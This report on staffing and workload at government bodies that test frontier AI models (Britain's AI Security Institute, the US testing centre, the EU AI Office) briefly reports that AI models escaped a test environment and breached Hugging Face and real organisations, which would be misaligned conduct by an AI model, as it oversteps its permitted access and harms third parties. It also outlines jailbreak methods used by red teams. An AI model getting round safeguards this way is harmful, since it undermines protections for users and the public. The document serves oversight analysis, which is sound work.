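# Staffing and prioritisation of government bodies that inspect frontier AI developers

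## What government inspectors of frontier AI do, and how their work arrives

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Britain, the United States and the European Union each run a public body that examines these companies or their models, with teams that range from tens to a few hundred people. Such a body is called an inspection body, whatever its legal powers. Its staff do evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and audits, which check a company's practices, records and claims against a stated standard. The number of inspectors needed depends partly on how much there is to inspect and partly on timing, because much of the work arrives on dates that the inspectors do not choose.

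### Institutes, regulators and private auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This access can lapse. In September 2026 the institute wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and the press reported that month that the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country reliant on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

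The American testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary testing. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Hatheway's opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and that a centre which describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" is not an independent evaluator. She is right that a voluntary tester cannot stop a release, but voluntary tests have changed products. Anthropic says its work with the centre showed that claiming a human had already reviewed something, or swapping characters in the text, could get round its safeguards, and that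 it then fixed these weaknesses (Rozen and Godoy, *What we know about US stress tests*).

The EU's AI Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Each request carries a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that stalls a voluntary institute, by contrast, risks losing some goodwill.

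Private auditors examine a company by agreement, largely on the company's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some, such as the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, mostly test models from outside. Embedded evaluators, a newer arrangement, are outside assessors who work inside the developer with access to staff and systems much like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, which illustrates why a government might want its own inspectors.

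### Four streams of work

Scheduled audits are the only stream of work whose dates the inspection body sets itself. They call for an auditor, with technical help, to read a developer's safety procedures, interview staff, and compare the company's claims with its logs and permissions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), a paper about outside assessors, indicates what such audits might cover. It recommends that assessors examine how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue what their makers intend. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) goes further for government regulators, suggesting that it might make sense to base some of them permanently in developers' offices.

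Developers set the schedule for testing before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Government testers have had the same trouble. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model the same week.

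This second stream needs people who can break into computer networks, biologists and chemists who can judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, and engineers to run the tests. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what the models can do without them, and that evaluators from other agencies may join in through a task force.

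Complaints and whistleblower reports arrive whenever an outsider or an employee decides to send them. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) compares the three channels that the AI Office opened in August 2026. Anyone may file a complaint, though not anonymously. Insiders can use a secure inbox that lets them stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can submit a reasoned case against the model's provider. The first person to handle a message needs to know the law and be good at triage (sorting cases by urgency and likely harm). Protecting a source's identity is a separate skill. Serious messages then go to a technical specialist, who is probably already working on something else.

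Inspectors cannot schedule incident work. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company may even choose when inspectors hear of an incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. Incident work takes people who can preserve evidence, read logs and reconstruct an intrusion. Largely the same people test models' hacking ability before release, so an incident during such a test takes them off work that is also urgent.

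The body's scheduled work consists of audits and tests it plans in advance, while its reactive work responds to complaints, whistleblower reports, incidents and sudden releases. A pre-release test can be either, depending on how much warning the developer gives.

### How many developers, how many releases

The number of developers depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, counts models whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), the threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risks. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 such models, from 12 developers, plus 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The list is now dated, and it does not include DeepSeek, whose V4 model was, by the company's own account, only three to six months behind the leaders in April 2026.

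By one count, there were 13 frontier AI developers as of October 2026. These are the five companies that had a testing agreement with the American centre in May (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), two more that signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House in September (Meta and Nvidia), and the six firms that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* treats as China's leading ones. The count is approximate, because it leaves out Mistral, the French developer, and includes Nvidia, which mostly sells chips. The AI Office has to deal with far more companies, because its remit covers general-purpose models well below the frontier. Its August requests about copyright and training data alone went to more than 30 companies.

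Releases are harder to count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, which implies roughly 20 new ones during 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a 2027 total of about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. Counting each new version but not variants such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, at least seven models from five developers had come out or were in use by October 2026: GPT-5.5 and Astra from OpenAI, Mythos and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, DeepSeek's V4, and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

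Testers' workload is probably heavier than 20 models a year, because Epoch counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. An evaluator may well have to test both, then retest one after its safeguards change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

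### Police patrols and fire alarms

An inspection body can't examine everything closely, so it has to decide whether to look for problems itself or wait for others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, called these approaches "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, and political scientists still use the terms. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative to find violations and discourage new ones (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). The manual's example is the yearly round of budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, bring charges and seek remedies, and it then concentrates on what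 they report. The manual's example is from 2014, when press and inspector-general reports about veterans who died while waiting for hospital care led to investigations and a new law.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress does not neglect its duty by relying on alarms, because patrols are costly and much of the work goes into examining agencies that have done nothing wrong, while a complaint identifies a particular decision and injured party. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars as divided between those who think that delegating to expert officials amounts to abdication and those who assume that oversight solves the problem.

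Both approaches have blind spots that carry over to AI. Patrols miss problems that fall outside their sample or occur between visits; inspectors who visit in March won't see a model that the developer trains in April. Alarms miss problems that outsiders can't see, or that the people who can see them would rather not report. For frontier developers, the gap in alarms seems more serious. The veterans in 2014 knew that they were waiting, but people put at risk by a badly secured model inside a company may not know that the model exists. GovAI argues for embedded assessment because much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. In the EU, the complaints tool for the general public also excludes the duties specific to general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to rely on insiders and on companies that build on the model to report breaches of those duties.

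An inspection body that only responds to reports of problems will eventually have a coverage gap, meaning a developer, a kind of risk or a stage of development that goes unexamined for longer than the body's own rules allow. This is a reason to do some routine inspections, however well the reporting works. But routine inspections take up staff time, and some inspectors must be free to respond when a problem is reported.

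### Why a fully booked team fails at urgent work

Utilisation, u, is the share of inspectors' available hours already committed to work. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, delays grow sharply as u approaches 100% if work arrives irregularly. A manager under pressure to show results will want u close to that level.

Take a single inspector. Matters arrive at random at an average rate λ, and she finishes them at an average rate μ, so a job takes 1/μ on average and u = λ/μ. Over the long run the probability that she has exactly n matters on her desk is (1 − u)uⁿ, and the average number is u/(1 − u). A new arrival has to wait for all of these, and each takes 1/μ on average, so

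mean wait = u/(1 − u) × mean job length.

The wait is 4 job lengths at 80% utilisation and 19 at 95%, almost five times as long. As utilisation approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose a biology test takes four working days, the time SecureBio had with Astra, and the body's only biologist is booked for 80% of her time. A new test will wait an average of 16 working days before she can start it. A developer that gives 10 to 14 days' notice will usually have released the model by then.

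The formula makes the strong assumptions that arrivals are independent and come at a steady average rate, that job lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs, a few very long ones), and that a single server takes matters in order and nobody leaves the queue. Real work departs from these assumptions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the wait. If every job took the same time, the wait would halve. If arrivals clump, so that the gaps between them vary twice as much as the formula assumes (in standard deviation), the wait at 80% rises from 4 job lengths to about 10. Releases and incidents do seem to clump, as in April and July 2026. Scheduled audits are not random, and a sensible planner spaces them out. The figures are therefore better as a guide to the general pattern than as a forecast for any actual office.

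The single-server assumption looks the least realistic for a team of dozens, and waits are much shorter if the inspectors can all do each other's jobs. The table gives the mean wait in job lengths, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Utilisation | One inspector | Two who can replace each other | Ten who can replace one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
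| 90% | 9 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

Most inspectors of frontier AI cannot do one another's work. A virologist cannot reconstruct a network intrusion, and a lawyer who handles whistleblowers cannot test a model's safeguards. A body with ten inspectors may therefore have five queues with two inspectors each, or ten queues with one, and an urgent matter can wait for the right specialist while other inspectors have time to spare. The waiting times in the left-hand columns of the table then apply, whatever the body's headcount.

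Triage gets the most urgent matters handled sooner but adds no staff hours. If urgent and ordinary jobs take about equally long, the ordinary jobs wait longer by the same total time that the urgent ones save. Stopping a scheduled audit halfway frees a specialist immediately but leaves a coverage gap later if nobody goes back to finish it. The remaining option is a surge reserve, which is time that the body deliberately leaves uncommitted. A team of specialists needs a reserve in each speciality, because spare hours in the legal department don't reduce a backlog in biology.

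## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute probably comes closer than any other government body that tests AI models to having several specialists in each field. Rishi Sunak's government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the science department until Andy Burnham's government disbanded that department in 2026, and the institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. It is the clearest case of a well-staffed body without legal power, since it tests only by agreement.

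### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, according to the science department's accounts for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). It also employs policy, operations and strategy teams, but its website does not give their size, so it is unclear how far above 100 the total is. The Indian Express put the whole workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably covers only technical staff.

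Reported figures for the institute's funding differ because they cover different periods. According to Mint, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The department's accounts instead list the £240 million as a four-year total within a research settlement for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The £66 million is the institute's own figure for each financial year. If the £60 million and £66 million figures cover the same spending, the budget will fall by about a tenth before inflation, but the institute may also have money from outside the settlement.

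The Indian Express gives a third figure, £360 million, without saying what period it covers. It may be everything the government has committed since 2023. Subtracting the £240 million leaves £120 million for the roughly two and a half years before April 2026, or about £50 million a year, which would fit a body whose budget was growing towards £66 million. The department's published breakdown of spending neither confirms nor rules out this guess, because the institute was part of the core department and isn't listed separately, as bodies such as the communications regulator Ofcom are (£34 million in 2025–26).

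Technical salaries take up little of this money. Staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000, plus a government pension contribution of about £21,600. A hundred people on that package would cost less than £17 million a year before payroll taxes, or about a quarter of the £66 million. The rest has to cover costs including other staff, computing and grants to outside researchers. The budget alone probably doesn't keep the technical staff near 100, and what the institute can offer each recruit seems to limit hiring more.

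### Hiring against the AI companies

The AI Security Institute's pay scale is an attempt to get around the limits of civil service salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. According to *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 job advertisement from the institute, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base.

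This is still far below what the companies pay. Many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Those staff presumably expect to leave, so turnover could matter as much as headcount. The institute's public description of its workforce includes neither a turnover rate nor the number of vacancies.

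Civil servants in Britain normally have to win their posts in a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which oversees this rule, can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay, and they cite the Commission's January 2026 article on urgent and specialist recruitment. The institute also takes people on secondment, so they work there temporarily while still employed elsewhere.

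The institute's usual hiring process is slow. A candidate for the August post faced four interviews and a take-home test, then security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes further obstacles, including rigid promotion structures and clearance rules that can stop experts without a long history of British residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute would be unable to recruit a second virologist within the 10 to 14 days' notice that developers often give outside evaluators. Any reserve staff for surges in work must already be on the payroll, or on call through a secondment or contract agreed in advance.

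### What it tests

The institute organises its research by type of risk. It lists seven areas as examples: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control (keeping a model in check even if it is somewhat misaligned), autonomy, human influence, and society's resilience to AI. It also studies the risks of chemical and biological weapons. A hundred technical staff divided evenly among the seven areas would put about 14 in each, and some of those staff study remedies instead of testing models.

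Much of the work is done before a model arrives. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests whether models can hack, work alone for long periods and do AI research, and it also builds the tests. These include cyber ranges (simulated networks to attack) and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The team has to keep building harder tests as models improve. In December 2025 DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026, after tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, the UK government was telling business leaders that the institute now estimated frontier capabilities were doubling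 every four months.

The department counted more than 30 models tested by the time of its accounts. Over roughly two and a half years, that is about 12 a year, fewer than the 20 or so large new models that Epoch AI's projection implied for 2026, so the institute has to choose which models to test. Henry de Zoete, its director, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute's relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported. This approach is sensible for a research team with limited time, but it is a weaker basis for inspection because it sets no limit on how long a developer can go unexamined. Without such a limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute has a coverage gap.

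The department says the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and it has tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute does not need permission to test these, but unless the developer shares a model early, it can start only after release, when the developer can no longer recall copies that people have downloaded.

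### Six hours to break a safeguard

The institute's best-documented test is the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 by its red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses. The Indian Express described the team's method in another session, in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways for the ingredients. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it listed materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions. The team reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.

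Tests of this kind are taking longer. The department reported in December 2025 that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Another increase of that size would turn the six hours into 240, or 30 working days for one person, which is more than twice the notice that outside evaluators often get. The next increase could be larger or smaller, and better automated attacks might cut the time. Still, as safeguards improve, testers have to spend longer on each model before they can say anything useful about it. If they find no way past the safeguards, they also have to decide when to stop.

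The length of a full pre-release test is harder to establish. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, but it had access before the announcement, so the work may have taken much longer. The hours for one jailbreak also exclude preparation, write-up and any retest after a fix.

### What it leaves out

The institute deliberately leaves some issues out of its work. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and narrowed its purpose. Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not take on bias or freedom of speech.

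The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Indian Express reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers create and train the leading models. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the privileged access excludes training. Either way, the institute mainly examines finished or nearly finished models and doesn't carry out the kind of internal audit that GovAI recommends for embedded assessors. Having more staff would not change this unless the companies agreed to give them access.

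### The White House request

Until September 2026 the voluntary system gave the institute unusual access. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos in April. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

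That access lapsed with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

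The American official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American testers had access to each model first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the news in a speech the next day. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives talk (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

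The figure of 17 days usually given for the loss of access is the time between the two press reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from the model's launch, and Narayan's announcement doesn't make clear when the institute would receive it. Outside evaluators often get less than 17 days' notice, so a developer could have announced, finished and released a model within even the shorter period. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed.

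The damage was therefore small, but neither the size of the institute's team nor the quality of its work protected it. The companies had cooperated for years, and OpenAI had given the institute Astra only weeks earlier. The request came from the companies' own government, and ministers had to intervene to get it withdrawn.

### Goodwill or a statute

The British government has so far defended the voluntary approach. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and she replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a team of AI testers does, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began inside a developer's own test, before any customer used the models involved. In September Chi Onwurah,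 who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

A better argument for relying on goodwill is what the institute has obtained with it. The institute began testing without waiting for an act of Parliament, and it sees models before release, when developers can still fix them easily. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". A developer under legal compulsion might plausibly communicate through lawyers and supply only what the law required, but nobody can test this without a comparable British body that has legal powers.

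Supporters of a statute can point out that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but can't require a company to fix one or delay a release. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that a number of those cases were already illegal (Westminster Brief). Her example is a better argument for a power to delay releases than for more testers, because companies don't currently have to act on a bad test result.

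The institute's dependence on invitations may also affect what it publishes. It keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable in research on dangers such as anthrax production, and there is no sign that the institute has softened a finding to please a developer, but outsiders have little means of checking. Parliament has also had difficulty questioning the institute. The Commons business committee asked to meet it in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A statute setting out developers' obligations to the institute could also cover its obligations to Parliament.

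A statute would have helped less in September. A British law could require developers to submit models before offering them to British customers, which would deal with a company that stalled or chose which models to show. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so such a law would not have covered it. If the US government forbade a transfer that British law required, the developer could comply with both by not offering the model in Britain. The case for a statute is therefore strongest for reluctant companies, and the 17 days are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

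Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation would end the reliance on goodwill, but they suggest that the institute should also do useful work that doesn't depend on early access. It could help to set requirements for private British testing firms or develop methods for tracing the actions of AI agents. They warn against overstretching its technical staff. This warning applies to their own proposals too, because unless the institute hires more people, the same hundred or so who test the models would have to do this work.

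## The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that Britain's institute lacks, but fewer technical staff to use them. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and started work in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to answer its questions and follow the AI Act. About half of its 145 staff work in the two units that enforce the Act.

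### What the Office may do and what it must do

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models may pose systemic risks have further duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such risks: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyber-attacks, manipulating people, and damage to fundamental rights.

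*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give access, including to source code if asked. Article 93 lets the Office require changes and, in extreme cases, take the model off the European market. Before using Article 92 or 93, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

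Under Article 101, fines for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq says this ceiling applies to a company that refuses information or access, and the wording of Article 101 supports that reading because it sets a single ceiling for all the breaches it covers. Christoph puts the ceiling for such a refusal at 1%, a figure Mondaq attributes to a separate article on misleading information about AI systems. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the difference between the two ceilings would be about €6 billion.

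Outsiders can also bring matters to the Office. Article 89 lets companies that build on another firm's model complain about its provider. Article 90 lets a panel of 60 independent scientists send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). A complaint can supply the facts for an inquiry, and an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. In both cases the Office decides whether to go further.

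The Office's mandatory work is therefore mostly reading complaints, alerts and incident reports. Companies must send incident reports immediately, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines are all optional. None of these articles specifies how often the Office must examine a developer, so the law doesn't guarantee a baseline inspection, the minimum examination that every supervised company would receive in each period. A short-staffed Office could comply with the law by reading what it receives, without ever evaluating a model.

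The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, has given the Office more work that it can't pass on. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Office is now solely responsible under the Act for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If it is too busy to handle one of these cases, no national authority will take over. For these systems, the Office can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. Mondaq mentions no such power over the models themselves, and without one it would be much harder to check how a developer trains and guards a model before turning it into a product.

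It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, which left it uncertain whether the July intrusion at Hugging Face was covered, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Counting the staff

In the most detailed count, a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said the Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. The other four teams do work such as promoting robotics and AI in health care.

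Most of the other published figures fit this count once the dates and units are matched. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 for the two enforcement units together, one fewer. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had "over 40" of the Office's more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September. The differences may be due to a few people leaving and others arriving over the summer, or to the counts treating part-timers and secondees differently.

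Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She must be counting one unit, probably the safety unit, since Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* describes the same 35 as the people who supervise the most powerful models. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the two units' exact division of responsibility for AI agents unclear.

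The Office has grown quickly, though more slowly than it planned. In December 2024 it had around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). In September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, bringing the total to about 160. Seven months after that deadline it had about 145, which was below that target but above an older goal of 140 full-time posts.

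The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis rounds this to 40 and says the posts would go to the two enforcement units. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gave a figure of 53, which also covered staff to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. The other 15 may be existing staff whom the Commission intends to move, but this is a guess. If all 38 posts are funded and filled, the two units will have about 110 people.

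### Why hiring is slow

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to recruitment in September 2025. Job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, but these salaries are still far below what AI companies pay. The Commission's pay scales leave little room to offer more. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

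The pool of candidates is also small. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and recruiters feel some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this balance was an unwritten political wish rather than a formal rule. Many European experts have already left for the United States, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. At least two people moved from the Office to the British institute in 2025.

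Senior posts have been just as slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later, around the start of enforcement in August 2026.

Even at the top of the advertised range, salaries for the 38 extra staff would total about $4.6 million a year, a small sum beside the fines the Act allows. The Office seems to be limited less by this cost than by the number of posts the budget authorises and what it can offer each recruit. Politis reports that the latest vacancies are contract positions, which may be quicker to create than permanent ones. But if the contracts are short, the Office will have to replace people soon after they have learned how a particular developer works.

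Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract is for testing AI agents. The scientific panel can also supply evaluators, although it first met only shortly before enforcement began, about a year after the rules establishing it took effect. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Office also needs its own staff who can tell a contractor what to test and recognise a poor result.

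### The calls for 160 and 200 staff

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He compared this with the 200 staff the Commission had promised for its team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and with Britain's institute, which he put at over 150. He also said most of the capacity should go to the most advanced models, which implies at least 100 people for that work, compared with 38 in the safety unit in July 2026.

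These comparisons show that the EU has found staff to enforce a law when it wanted to, but they are a weak guide to how many people the AI Office needs. Britain's institute does a lot of research and no enforcement, and the Digital Services Act team supervises platforms, which requires different skills.

Pour Demain, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 and finds that projected staffing and budgets look inadequate. Christoph reports this but doesn't explain how Pour Demain calculated the figure or make clear which staff it covers. The target is a little over twice the present 72 staff of both enforcement units combined, or more than four times the 38 in the safety unit alone.

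The target looks attainable if it covers both units, which grew from about 30 people to 72 in 19 months. The 2027 posts would bring them to 110, and the Office could add the remaining 50 over three years, more slowly than it has already grown.

Epoch AI's forecast of the number of large models is too wide to show whether 160 staff would be enough. With 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028, the Office would have about 0.5 to 1.5 staff per model, and the number of models could grow further in 2029 and 2030. A better estimate would start from tasks, such as how many days an evaluation takes and how many evaluations the Office wants to do each year.

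If the safety unit's 38 people were spread evenly over the five kinds of systemic risk that the Commission names, each would have seven or eight. They probably are not. Virkkunen said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", so it may have only a handful of people who can judge a test for biological-weapons risk. An increase to 160 staff would not reduce the biologists' backlog if the new hires were mostly lawyers and security experts.

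### Who pays

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require model providers to pay a supervisory fee to fund their inspection, so money for the Office's new posts has to compete with other spending in the EU budget.

The Digital Services Act does have such a fee. Under Article 43, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines each year for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had fixed its method for counting users in those decisions when it should have used a delegated act, a type of rule that Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

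The companies won on procedural grounds, so the ruling doesn't count against charging a fee as such. But the same fee would be a poor way to charge AI developers, because its ceiling is based on net income. The ceiling falls to zero for a company that makes a loss, however dangerous its models are and however much work it takes to inspect them.

### The first requests for information

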